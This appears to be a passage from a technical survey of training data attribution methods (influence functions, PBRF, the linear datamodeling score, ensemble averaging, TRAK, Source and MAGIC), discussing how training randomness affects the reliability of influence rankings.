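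Both objections are correct if the aim is to find the examples that changed the prediction. They matter less here because Hanawa and colleagues wanted to show users a convincing precedent. A dog on a sofa is a poor precedent for a cat, even if it contributed a lot to the prediction. The tests are therefore reasonable for choosing examples to show users, but they can't replace retraining as a measure of influence. As a replacement for retraining, Karthikeyan and Søgaard suggest checking whether a method can find deliberately poisoned training examples.

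The model randomization test also shows why a stable ranking may be worthless. Hanawa and colleagues found that rankings by raw input similarity had a correlation of 1.00 between the trained and untrained models on every dataset. These rankings are the same in every run and contain no information about the model. Even rankings by similarity between the network's hidden features had a correlation of 0.79 on MNIST, so an untrained network gave much of the same ranking.

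Grad-Cos can have the same problem. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that

$$\text{Grad-Cos}(z,z') = \cos(r,r')\,\cos(x,x'),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the raw inputs and $r$ and $r'$ are the errors in the predicted class probabilities. With only two classes, $\cos(r,r')$ is always +1 or −1, depending on whether the labels match. Grad-Cos then gives exactly the same ranking for every run, and even for an untrained model. It would look perfectly reliable in a comparison between seeds.

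Instability can also make a method pass the model randomization test. Random numbers would pass, since they have no correlation with anything. Influence functions passed with a correlation of 0.05 between the trained and untrained MNIST networks, but in the 2021 experiment their correlation between two *trained* networks was also close to zero. A pass is therefore informative only if the rankings from separately trained networks agree.

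### Are influence functions answering a different question?

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, asked why influence functions match retraining so badly in neural networks. They split the mismatch into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the initial parameters and continuing from the trained ones. Influence functions describe small changes around the trained parameters, so they are closer to continued training.
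- The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as penalizing any movement away from the trained parameters.
- The non-convergence gap arises when training stops early. If training then continues without the example, most of the change may come from the extra training.
- The linearization error comes from treating the effect of removal as a straight line.
- The solver error comes from approximating the inverse Hessian.

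They call only the linearization and solver parts errors. The three gaps, in their view, are differences between one question and another. To test this, they defined a new quantity that leaves out the gaps, called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of parameters $\theta$ that minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\hat\theta)\big)\;-\;\frac1n L(z;\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2.$$

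Here $f$ is the network's output, $\hat\theta$ are the trained parameters and $\lambda$ is the damping. The first term penalizes changes in the predictions on the training data. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new output is from the old one in a way that depends on the loss. For the loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, it is half the squared difference between the two outputs. The second term pushes up the loss on $z$, as removing $z$ would. The last term keeps the parameters close to $\hat\theta$. Without the second term, the minimum would be at $\hat\theta$, so any change must come from removing $z$.

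Suppose a model with one parameter has 100 training examples, 50 with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and 50 with loss $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$. The best value is 0, but training stops early at −0.25. Removing one example of the first kind and then training to the end moves the parameter to −0.010 and lowers the loss on a test example identical to the removed one from 0.781 to 0.510. This makes the removed example look harmful, but nearly all of the improvement came from the extra training. The PBRF without damping instead moves the parameter to −0.2626, which raises the test loss by 0.016 and correctly marks the example as helpful. The influence-function estimate is almost the same, at −0.2625.

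In their experiments, Bae and colleagues trained a network, removed 20 randomly chosen training examples one at a time, and compared the estimated changes in test loss with three kinds of measured change. These are the Spearman correlations with influence functions on a tenth of MNIST:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
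| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals, a correlation can easily be off by 0.2 or more, so the differences between networks mean little. But the difference between retraining from scratch and the PBRF is much too large and consistent to be due to chance. For logistic regression, where the theory's assumptions hold, influence functions had a Spearman correlation of 0.987 with retraining.

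The researchers also measured each part by how much it changed the network's outputs on the training data. The three gaps were larger than the two errors on every neural network task, usually at least ten times as large. For a small language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest. More weight decay reduced all five parts. More damping reduced both errors but widened the proximity gap. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong effect of depth.

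Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions aren't fragile, and that they accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually assume, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The evidence supports the claim about accuracy, except perhaps for LeNet. But they designed the PBRF to match what influence functions compute, so a high correlation between the two mainly confirms that the approximations in the calculation are good. They argue that some uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't require knowing exactly what retraining would do, but someone who intends to delete data and retrain does need to know that.

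Their answer leaves the variation between seeds unresolved. The PBRF starts from one run's trained parameters $\hat\theta$ and stays close to them, so each run has its own PBRF. Influence functions could match the PBRF perfectly in each of two runs and still give unrelated rankings. If influence functions are as accurate as the table suggests, the near-zero agreement between runs in the 2021 experiment would mean the PBRFs disagreed too. Bae and colleagues retrained from the same initialization each time and did not compare seeds, so whether PBRFs disagree between seeds remains to be tested.

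Their account may also overstate the effect of the change of question. They didn't average the retrained models over seeds, so the warm-start gap includes any random differences between the original run and the retrained one.

### The linear datamodeling score

Removing many examples at once produces a larger effect, which is easier to measure. This is the idea behind the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023 together with TRAK. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, compute it as follows:

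1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training data, for example 100 subsets that each contain half of the examples.
2. Train $R$ models on each subset with different seeds, and average their outputs for one test example.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the training examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the $M$ predictions and the $M$ averaged outputs.
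5. Repeat this for many test examples and average the correlations.

Suppose four training examples have influence scores of 4, 1, 0 and −2. Adding the scores in each subset gives predictions of 5 for the first and second examples, 2 for the first and fourth, 1 for the second and third, and −2 for the third and fourth. If models retrained on these subsets give the correct class average scores of 2.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 0.4, respectively, the predictions rank the middle two subsets in the wrong order, and the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured values is 0.8.

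The LDS needs far fewer models than LOO influence because each retrained model tests the scores of all the training examples together. *dattri* provides 5,000 retrained models for measuring the LOO correlation of one MNIST classifier, but only 100 for the LDS. Bae and colleagues trained 2,000 models for CIFAR-10, using 20 seeds for each of 100 subsets. One LOO run for each of the 50,000 images would take 25 times as many models, even without averaging over seeds.

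Training on random halves of the data also gives a much larger signal than removing one example. If the effects of single examples add up and have a variance of $v$, the output's variance across random subsets containing half of the $n$ examples is about $nv/4$. For 1,000 examples, that is 250 times the variance from removing one example, while the noise from retraining stays roughly the same.

Suppose the effects of single examples have a standard deviation of 0.001, and changing the seed varies the output with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise-to-signal ratio is the variance from training randomness divided by the variance from changing the data. It is 10,000 for removing one example and 40 for half-size subsets. Averaging 20 retrainings per subset divides the noise variance by 20, which lowers the subset ratio to 2.

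In the simplest case, where effects add up exactly and retraining has no noise, a version of the LDS that uses Pearson correlation equals the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true effects of single examples, whatever the size of the subsets. So adding up hundreds of scores doesn't make a bad method look good in this case, because the sums average out the true differences between examples as much as the errors in the scores.

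Bae and colleagues (2024) computed the LDS for subsets of many sizes, and the correlations fell sharply for every method when the subsets left out only one example. If retraining had no noise and the effects of removing examples added up, subset size shouldn't matter. Noise in the retrained models is therefore the most likely reason for the drop, and low leave-one-out correlations are weak evidence that the methods are bad. LDS values also rose when the researchers averaged over more retrainings, as one would expect if noise had been hiding real agreement.

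The effects of training examples don't add up exactly in a neural network, so the LDS doesn't measure quite the same thing as LOO influence. This can be an advantage, for example when two training examples are identical. A random half of the data often contains only one or neither of them, so the LDS detects their joint effect, while LOO influence is zero for both. But the LDS uses models trained on only half of the data, which may behave differently from the model that someone wants to explain. Bae and colleagues found in 2022 that the linearization error of influence functions rose sharply as they removed more examples.

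The LDS also scores a method on all the training examples together, whereas most users look only at the top of the ranking. For this reason, Bae and colleagues also ran a removal test in 2024. For each of 100 test examples that the model classified correctly, they removed the training examples with the highest scores, retrained with three seeds and checked whether the prediction became wrong. On CIFAR-10, their own method, Source, which follows the effect of an example through several stages of training, was the best at finding images whose removal changed the prediction, but it wasn't the best by LDS. So even with less noise, the method that ranks best can depend on the test.

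### How much noise is left?

Averaging over a few seeds does not remove all the noise from the LDS. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured the remaining noise by training thousands of models on half-size subsets, with up to 40 seeds per subset. The median noise-to-signal ratio over the test examples was 3.43 for ResNet-9, an image network, on CIFAR-10. It was 0.19 for the language model BERT on QNLI, the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text.

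On CIFAR-10, changing the seed altered the output much more than swapping one random half of the training data for another did. A likely reason is that the ResNet-9 runs started from scratch, whereas every BERT and GPT-2 run started from a pretrained model.

The GPT-2 figure isn't fully comparable with the others. Vary and colleagues used the same set of seeds for every WikiText-2 subset and subtracted the part of each seed's effect that was common to all subsets, so the ratio of 0.39 excludes that noise.

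The effect on the measured correlation follows from a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Noise that is independent of the predictions doesn't change the covariance between predictions and outputs, but it increases the variance of the outputs. If $\lambda$ now stands for the noise-to-signal ratio and $R$ for the number of retrainings per subset, the variance grows by a factor of $1+\lambda/R$, and

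$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

The share of the true correlation that remains is therefore:

| Model and data | One retraining | Five | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.475 | 0.770 | 0.924 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.917 | 0.982 | 0.995 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.848 | 0.963 | 0.990 |

A method with a true correlation of 0.6 on CIFAR-10 would appear to have about 0.29 with one retraining per subset, 0.46 with five and 0.55 with twenty. More subsets wouldn't help, because retraining noise affects every subset. The formula is exact for Pearson correlation. Vary and colleagues convert the result to Spearman correlation by assuming that predictions and outputs follow a bivariate normal distribution, and the average error from this conversion was below 0.006 in 220 tested settings.

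For a given test example, the noise shrinks every method's correlation by the same factor, so it shouldn't systematically favour one method over another if both are judged against the same retrained models. Comparisons between datasets are less reliable. With five retrainings, an observed correlation of 0.4 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.52 on CIFAR-10 but 0.41 on QNLI, so a method could look equally good on both when it is better on CIFAR-10.

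Vary and colleagues estimate the noise and subtract it instead of averaging it away. They train $R \ge 2$ models on each subset. Differences between models trained on the same subset can only come from the seed, so they use these differences to estimate the noise variance. They then divide it by $R$ and subtract the result from the variance of the averaged outputs. This leaves an estimate of the signal variance, which they use to compute the correlation.

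If each CIFAR-10 subset is retrained twice, the signal variance is 1 and the true correlation is 0.5, averaging the two outputs halves the noise variance from 3.43 to 1.715. The total variance is then 2.715, which lowers the observed correlation to about 0.30. Subtracting the estimated noise variance of 1.715 from the total returns the variance to 1 and the correlation to 0.5.

With two retrainings per subset, the correction reproduced the usual five-seed LDS as accurately as direct averaging did, using between a half and a fifth as many retrained models in total. If the aim is to estimate the noise-free value, the correction's advantage grows with the budget. In theory, halving the error takes four times as many models with the correction but about eight times as many with simple averaging, because averaging must divide the budget between more seeds and more subsets.

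The Spearman correlation is also too low on average when there are few subsets. If the true value is 0.5 and the data are normally distributed, the expected result is about 0.41 with four subsets and 0.495 with 100. Vary and colleagues remove this bias with another classical formula. With the correction, 32 subsets gave the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 96 did without it. The influence scores are also noisy, and the researchers estimate the effect of that noise separately.

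These corrections would do little for LOO influence. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, removing one image should produce about 12,500 times less signal variance than changing a random half, if the images' effects are additive. The noise-to-signal ratio would then be about 43,000 with independent seeds, and with one retraining per image, the measured correlation would be only about 0.5% of the true one. With two retrainings per image, the signal would make up less than one part in 20,000 of the measured variance. Even a small error in the noise estimate would be larger than the signal, so subtracting the noise would not give a reliable estimate of the signal.

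## Does averaging over several training runs make the rankings reliable?

Training randomness adds noise to both the influence scores and the retrained models used to judge them. One remedy is to average the scores from several training runs. Karthikeyan and Søgaard proposed this in 2021, and several later attribution methods include some form of it.

### Expected influence

Expected influence is the average of an example's influence over the parameter values that training could produce:

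$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\,I(z,z'\mid\theta)\,\big].$$

Nobody can compute this average exactly, so Karthikeyan and Søgaard estimate it by training several networks with different initializations and data orders, computing the scores in each, and taking the mean. They argue that the scores have to hold for models other than the one they came from, because someone who removes training examples to get rid of an unwanted bias will then train a new model.

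They kept the batch size and all other settings fixed for simplicity, and they acknowledge that this may give a biased sample of the possible models. They note that checkpoint TracIn is already a kind of expected Grad-Dot, because it adds up Grad-Dot scores from several points in one run. For leave-one-out (LOO) influence, they argue that the indirect effects of the other examples cancel out on average, but warn that the average could be noisy with few runs.

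To test the idea, they averaged the scores over one set of 20 networks and again over a second set of 20 different networks, then compared the two averages. In the table, each entry gives the agreement between two single runs, from the 50 pairs in the earlier baseline, followed by the agreement between the two averages:

| Method | MNIST: Pearson | MNIST: Spearman | MNIST: top-10% overlap | CoMNIST: Pearson | CoMNIST: Spearman | CoMNIST: top-10% overlap |
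|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO influence | 0.238 → 0.595 | 0.050 → 0.130 | 17% → 26% | 0.004 → 0.007 | 0.001 → −0.009 | 10% → 10% |
| Influence functions | 0.008 → 0.005 | 0.035 → −0.004 | 29% → 29% | 0.001 → −0.011 | 0.003 → 0.003 | 25% → 27% |
| TracIn, ideal form | 0.411 → 0.667 | 0.485 → 0.709 | 22% → 19% | 0.241 → 0.820 | 0.566 → 0.873 | 23% → 38% |
| TracIn, checkpoint form | 0.811 → 0.939 | 0.746 → 0.936 | 62% → 82% | 0.710 → 0.944 | 0.931 → 0.988 | 61% → 83% |
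| Representer Point Selection | 0.896 → 0.995 | 0.935 → 0.995 | 68% → 93% | 0.500 → 0.943 | 0.857 → 0.939 | 62% → 83% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.759 → 0.960 | 0.604 → 0.749 | 58% → 87% | 0.532 → 0.865 | 0.937 → 0.981 | 65% → 78% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.929 → 0.996 | 0.896 → 0.991 | 62% → 89% | 0.988 → 1.000 | 0.834 → 0.953 | 35% → 62% |

Averaging worked well for methods that were already fairly stable. With Representer Point Selection on MNIST, about seven of the 100 highest-ranked images differed between the two averaged rankings, compared with about 32 between two single runs.

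Averaging did not improve the top-10% overlap for influence functions, which stayed at about 29% on MNIST. This fits the earlier suggestion that some images get scores of large magnitude in every run, but with a random sign. The average of 20 such scores would still have an unusually large magnitude and a random sign.

Grad-Cos on CoMNIST improved more than its Pearson correlation suggests. Its Spearman correlation rose from 0.834 to 0.953, which in the simple two-class model used earlier corresponds to a rise within each class from about 0.34 to about 0.81. The two averages still disagree on 38% of the top tenth, even though their Pearson correlation rounds to 1.000.

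On MNIST, averaging the ideal form of TracIn raised both correlations but slightly lowered the overlap. If the first five images in each run got extreme scores because they came early, they could stay near the top even after averaging. Twenty runs would then fill the top 100 with images that happened to come early.

### How much should averaging help?

Suppose again that each score combines a part shared by every run with independent noise, so that the correlation $r$ between two single runs is the shared part's share of the variance. Averaging $k$ runs divides the noise variance by $k$ and leaves the shared part alone, so two separate averages of $k$ runs should have a correlation of

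$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

Psychologists know this as the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to predict how much more reliable a longer test would be. Karthikeyan and Søgaard don't apply it. The predictions below come from putting their single-run Pearson correlations into the formula with $k=20$:

| Method | MNIST: predicted | MNIST: found | CoMNIST: predicted | CoMNIST: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
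| LOO influence | 0.86 | 0.595 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| Influence functions | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0.02 | −0.011 |
| TracIn, ideal form | 0.93 | 0.667 | 0.86 | 0.820 |
| TracIn, checkpoint form | 0.988 | 0.939 | 0.980 | 0.944 |
| Representer Point Selection | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.984 | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.865 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The formula predicts the results for Representer Point Selection and Grad-Cos almost exactly. The results for all the other methods are lower than it predicts, and those for LOO influence and ideal TracIn on MNIST are much lower.

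The single-run correlation for LOO influence, 0.238, already looked too high compared with 0.043 when only the initialization changed and 0.112 when only the data order changed. A true single-run correlation of 0.07, which is between those two values, would be enough to produce the correlation of 0.595 between averages.

A few extreme scores could explain the shortfall for ideal TracIn. The formula assumes every run is equally noisy. If one run in each set of 20 had noise with ten times the usual standard deviation, that run would dominate the average, and the predicted correlation would drop from 0.93 to about 0.70. Averaging ranks instead of raw scores would limit how much one run could distort the result, but it would discard information about the size of the effects.

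The formula also overestimates the benefit of averaging if agreement between runs varies across test images, because averaging can't help on images where the runs' scores are uncorrelated. Suppose that on CoMNIST the Grad-Dot scores from two runs had a correlation of 0.59 for nine tenths of the test images and zero for the rest. The mean correlation would be 0.53, as in the experiment, but averaging 20 runs would raise it to 0.87, which is close to the 0.865 found in the experiment and below the 0.96 the formula predicts.

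These explanations are guesses, and any of them could apply to any of the methods. The result for averages also comes from a single comparison between two sets of networks, so some of the shortfall could be due to chance.

The formula also gives the number of runs needed to reach a target correlation. For two averages to reach a correlation of 0.9, each needs $9(1-r)/r$ runs. On MNIST, that means three runs for checkpoint TracIn or Grad-Dot and 13 for ideal TracIn. For influence functions, with $r=0.008$, it means 1,116 runs. That figure is probably too low, since a correlation of 0.008 is hard to distinguish from zero, and at zero no number of runs would help.

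Averaging is even less practical for LOO influence because each run is a whole series of retrainings. Computing two averages of 20 runs on MNIST requires training 40,040 networks. On CoMNIST, where $r=0.004$, each average would need about 2,240 series of roughly 800 networks, or 1.8 million networks, to reach a correlation of 0.9.

### Methods with averaging built in

In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the training images. For each test image, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output from which training images it was trained on. Each training image's coefficient serves as its influence score. Because every network contributes to every coefficient, the fit averages over both training randomness and different training sets. The researchers describe their method as a study of a whole class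 of models rather than a specific one.

The correlation between predicted and actual average outputs for new subsets was above 0.99. But even with highly optimized code that trained each network in 17 seconds, training 300,000 of them would take about a week on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) designed TRAK to get similar accuracy from far fewer networks. TRAK treats a trained network as a linear model whose inputs are the gradients, compresses these gradients by multiplying them by a random matrix, and applies a standard formula for leave-one-out (LOO) influence in logistic regression. It then averages over networks trained on different random halves of the data. Park and colleagues argue that averaging is necessary because the training data can't, by definition, explain differences between seeds. They use random halves so that redundant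 examples get some credit.

On CIFAR-2, which contains only the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, TRAK's linear datamodeling score (LDS) rose from 0.096 with one network to 0.203 with five. On all of CIFAR-10, TRAK with 20 networks took 20 minutes in total and had an LDS of 0.271. Datamodels with 5,000 networks took 2,500 minutes and had an LDS of 0.199, though they can overtake TRAK with enough networks.

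Source, a method that Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, also aims to explain an average, the model's expected output over the random choices of training. But it can work from one run. It uses six checkpoints, divides training into a few segments, and treats the gradients and curvature as statistically steady within each segment. This accounts for the randomness of the batches along one training path but doesn't sample other initializations, so users can still average Source over several runs. Vary and colleagues averaged it over up to 30.

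### Cheaper substitutes for full training runs

Saving several checkpoints from each run takes almost no extra compute. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues averaged over 100 checkpoints each time and varied how many separate runs they came from. The LDS was 0.355 with 100 runs, 0.350 with ten and 0.329 with five. They also tried stopping every run early. With 100 networks and a smaller compressed size, the LDS was 0.265 after ten passes through the data and 0.308 after 25, so 40% of the training gave 86% of the LDS.

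Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, had less luck with checkpoints when all of them came from a single run. For TRAK on a small MNIST network, they report these scores:

| Number averaged | Separate training runs | Checkpoints of one run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| 3 | 0.217 | 0.170 |
| 5 | 0.275 | 0.188 |

Each added run raised the LDS by about 0.05 at first and by 0.03 later. Averaging three runs gave 1.78 times the single-run score and averaging five gave 2.25 times, close to $\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt5$. We would expect this growth if nearly all the variance in a single run's scores is noise, because averaging $k$ runs shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. Such growth can't continue for long, because it slows as the noise shrinks.

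Deng and colleagues propose two ways to get variety without separate training runs. One, the dropout ensemble, switches off a different random tenth of a trained network's units each time it computes the scores. With 25 such variants of a single network, the LDS on MNIST rose from 0.122 to 0.316, higher than with five separate runs. In most of their settings, dropout variants of five networks beat 25 ordinary networks with 80% less training.

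But TRAK also draws a new random matrix for each variant, and this alone can reduce noise. In a control experiment in the paper's appendix, the researchers left dropout off and only redrew the matrix. One network then reached an LDS of 0.210 with ten draws and 0.217 with 25. So about half to 70% of the improvement for one network came from removing noise that TRAK itself had added. Dropout does seem to help by itself, because dropout variants of one MNIST network matched ten separate runs for influence functions and Grad-Dot, which use no random matrix.

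The other proposal, the LoRA ensemble, fine-tunes several small sets of extra parameters on top of one trained network, each on a random half of the data. In a test on piano music generation, one base network with three such sets matched five separate networks, with 78% less training time, 61% less time to compute the scores and 80% less storage. The test was small, with about 13 million parameters per network and 5,000 training sequences.

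Dropout needs no extra training, but using 25 variants means computing the gradients 25 times. A faster version for TRAK reuses the gradients and roughly halves the time, but uses more memory. For the small MNIST network, memory use rose from 342 megabytes to almost 4.8 gigabytes with 25 variants.

None of these experiments measured whether starting from different base networks would give the same ranking. All variants of one network share its features and most of its errors, so averaging over them can't remove quirks specific to that network. The higher LDS is indirect evidence of better agreement, because two rankings that both predict retraining well can't be completely unrelated. But a comparison between disjoint ensembles, like the one from 2021, would be a much better test.

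### Forecasting whether a larger ensemble is worth it

Vary and colleagues found a way to predict how accurate a large ensemble would be from a very small one. Let $c$ be the noise-to-signal ratio of the influence scores, which means the variance of the noise in their predictions divided by the variance of the part common to all runs. If $\rho_K$ is the accuracy of an ensemble of $K$ members, measured as a Pearson version of the LDS with the retraining noise corrected, then the forecast for $E$ members is

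$$\rho_E = \rho_K\,\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}.$$

The method needs at least two members because it estimates $c$ from their differences. Subtracting one member's predictions from another's cancels the common part, and half of the remaining variance is the noise of one member.

Suppose two ensemble members together have an accuracy of 0.30 and $c$ is 4. The forecast accuracy is $0.30\times\sqrt{3/1.4}$, or 0.44, for ten members and only 0.52 for an infinite ensemble. Reaching 0.6 would therefore require a different method.

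The researchers tested the forecast with TRAK, Source, TracIn and EK-FAC, a widely used approximation of influence functions. Two members were usually enough for the forecast, but TRAK on CIFAR-10 with one network per member required five because its scores were so noisy. When converted to the usual Spearman scale, the forecasts were within 0.008 of the measured LDS on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on WikiText-2.

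The forecast is very accurate on average over many test examples, but it could be much worse for a single prediction. Measuring $\rho_K$ also requires a collection of models retrained on subsets of the data. Vary and colleagues used 300 or 400 subsets with 20 or 40 seeds each, and they have published these collections. The forecast gives only the large ensemble's accuracy, so anyone who wants its scores still has to train it.

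The same noise-to-signal ratio determines both accuracy and agreement between runs. Two single runs with a ratio of $c$ have a correlation of $r=1/(1+c)$, and substituting this into the Spearman–Brown formula gives $1/(1+c/k)$. An infinite ensemble can therefore improve on the accuracy of a single run by a factor of at most $1/\sqrt{r}$. Accuracy can rise by at most about 12% when two runs have a correlation of 0.8, but it can more than quadruple when the correlation is 0.05. Averaging may therefore help most for methods with unstable scores, provided that the runs share some signal.

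Influence functions can meet that condition, despite the 2021 result. An average of EK-FAC scores from ten fine-tuned GPT-2 models had an LDS of 0.464 on WikiText-2, so the scores cannot be pure noise. Two likely reasons for the difference are that EK-FAC uses a version of the curvature that is never negative and that all ten models started from the same pretrained parameters.

### Objections to averaging

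A mean can hide disagreement between runs. An example that scores +1 in half of the runs and −1 in the other half has the same mean as one that scores 0 every time. Publishing the standard deviation next to the mean would reveal the difference and requires no extra runs. Karthikeyan and Søgaard similarly showed the lowest and highest values across 20 single networks in a later experiment. More runs give a more precise mean but don't shrink this spread, so the next run can still easily give the wrong sign. There is a separate dispute over whether the mean is the right explanation for a particular model.

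A more serious problem is that averaging removes random error but leaves any error a method makes every time, so a stable ranking can still be wrong. Park and colleagues averaged TracIn over 100 networks on CIFAR-2 and got an LDS of only 0.056, while TRAK with five networks reached 0.203. Representer Point Selection had the most repeatable top-10% ranking on MNIST after averaging, but its average scores failed to pick out deliberately poisoned images on CoMNIST.

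The only good way to check an averaged ranking is to compare it with the results of retraining. Datamodels passed a demanding test of this kind. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and colleagues could make the networks' prediction wrong by using datamodels to choose fewer than 200 training images to remove, less than 0.4% of the data.

Most people can't afford to repeat the pretraining of a large language model just to check an influence ranking. For methods with moderate agreement between runs, averaging over a few runs helps a lot. At $r=0.8$, the formula gives an agreement of 0.92 for averages of three runs and 0.99 for averages of 20. Even two runs are useful, because they show roughly how many more would be needed.

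Fine-tuning one pretrained model several times takes less compute than repeating the pretraining, and Vary and colleagues built their BERT and GPT-2 ensembles this way. Such an ensemble averages over only the randomness of fine-tuning. Two of these ensembles could agree closely because they share a pretrained model, yet still differ from an ensemble built on a new pretraining run.

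## Should an influence score describe one training run or all possible runs?

Averaging influence scores across training runs treats the differences between runs as noise, but some of those differences may be real. If two runs produce different models, the correct explanations of those models can differ too.

In the toy model with examples A and B, training ends at −0.25 with A first and at 0.25 with B first. Without A, both runs would end at −0.5. For a test example identical to A, removing A therefore raises the test loss by 0.344 in the first run and by 0.844 in the second. Both are exact leave-one-out (LOO) scores. Their average, 0.594, is the expected influence for a random order, but it differs from the exact score for either run.

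Karthikeyan and Søgaard want scores that hold beyond one model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, argue that people often want to know how an example affected one specific model. They write the error of a method as two parts. If $f(w)$ is the output of a model trained with example weights $w$, and $\hat f(w)$ is the method's prediction, then over the randomness of training

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)])^2\big].$$

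A better method can reduce the first part. The second part is the variance between runs, which no function of the training data alone can predict. If the programmer fixes the initialization, the batches and every other random choice, the second part is zero and a perfect prediction is possible in principle.

### Different uses need different answers

| Aim | Runs that matter | What to estimate |
|---|---|---|
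| Explain an output of a model already in use | The run that produced the model | The example's effect in that run |
| Remove data and retrain once | One new run | The average effect and its spread |
| Remove data, retrain many times and keep the best model | The best of many new runs | The effect on the best results |
| Make results more repeatable | All runs | The effect on the variance between runs |

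An example in *f-INE* shows how the second aim differs from the third. Removing training example $d_1$ always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing $d_2$ raises it by 1 point, but only in a tenth of runs, so the mean effects are equal. Someone who retrains once should probably remove $d_1$, because removing $d_2$ usually achieves nothing. But removing $d_2$ gives someone who retrains 20 times and keeps the best model an 88% chance of gaining the full point at least once.

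A single-run score is also the relevant one when a developer deletes an example and retrains with the same seed and otherwise identical batches. But the developer can't safely rely on that score if they also add new data or change the batch size.

### Differentiating through one training run

Unrolled differentiation estimates how one particular run would have changed if one example had been given a slightly different weight. It keeps the initialization and batches fixed and tracks the effect of that change through every later step.

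Suppose each update multiplies the gradient of $z$ by $1-\epsilon$, so that $\epsilon=1$ removes the example completely. The response $r_t$ is the derivative of the parameters $\theta_t$ with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon=0$. It starts at zero, because the initial parameters don't depend on the data. Differentiating the update rule of stochastic gradient descent gives

$$r_{t+1} = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,r_t + \frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\mathbf{1}[z\in B_t]\,\nabla L(z;\theta_t),$$

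where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the average loss on batch $B_t$, and $\mathbf{1}[z\in B_t]$ is 1 if the batch contains $z$ and 0 otherwise. The last term is the push that $z$ would no longer give. The first term describes what later training does to the displacement. With small steps, it shrinks along steep directions, barely changes along flat ones and grows where the curvature is negative.

In the toy run with A first, the response to removing A is −0.5 after the first step and −0.25 after the second. The second value correctly predicts that the parameter would end at −0.5 without A instead of −0.25. Multiplying this response by the gradient of the test loss gives an influence score of 0.3125, slightly below the true 0.344. With B first, the response is −0.75, which again predicts the parameter exactly, but the score is 0.5625 and the true value is 0.844. The scores are too low because the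 calculation treats the test loss as linear.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that this recursion needs no stored history of the training run and no explicit Hessian, and that the computation it requires grows only in proportion to the length of training. However, it needs a separate response for every training example, and each response has as many entries as the model has parameters. A dataset of 50,000 images therefore needs 50,000 such responses.

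### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, avoids this by working backward from the test example. For plain stochastic gradient descent with $T$ steps, it starts from the gradient of the test loss at the end of training, $\Delta_T=\nabla L(z';\theta_T)$, and carries it back through each step:

$$\Delta_t=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,\Delta_{t+1}, \qquad I(z,z')=\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla L(z;\theta_t)\cdot\Delta_{t+1}.$$

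One backward pass gives the scores of all training examples for one test example. The sum looks like TracIn's, but TracIn uses the test gradient at each step, while $\Delta_{t+1}$ includes the effect of all later training. For the toy run with A first, the result is again 0.3125.

The backward pass needs the parameters from every earlier step, and storing them all would take too much memory. MAGIC therefore uses REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025). REPLAY computes metagradients, which are gradients of a trained model's output with respect to choices made before training, such as the weights of the examples. It saves a few training states and recomputes the others as needed. For $T$ training steps, this takes on the order of $T\log T$ extra steps and memory for about $\log T$ states.

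To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the data, retrained with all randomness fixed and computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS). With 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for ResNet-9, compared with about 0.25 for the better of TRAK and EK-FAC. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while the other two methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted how much the loss changed, while the other methods' predictions were off by orders of magnitude.

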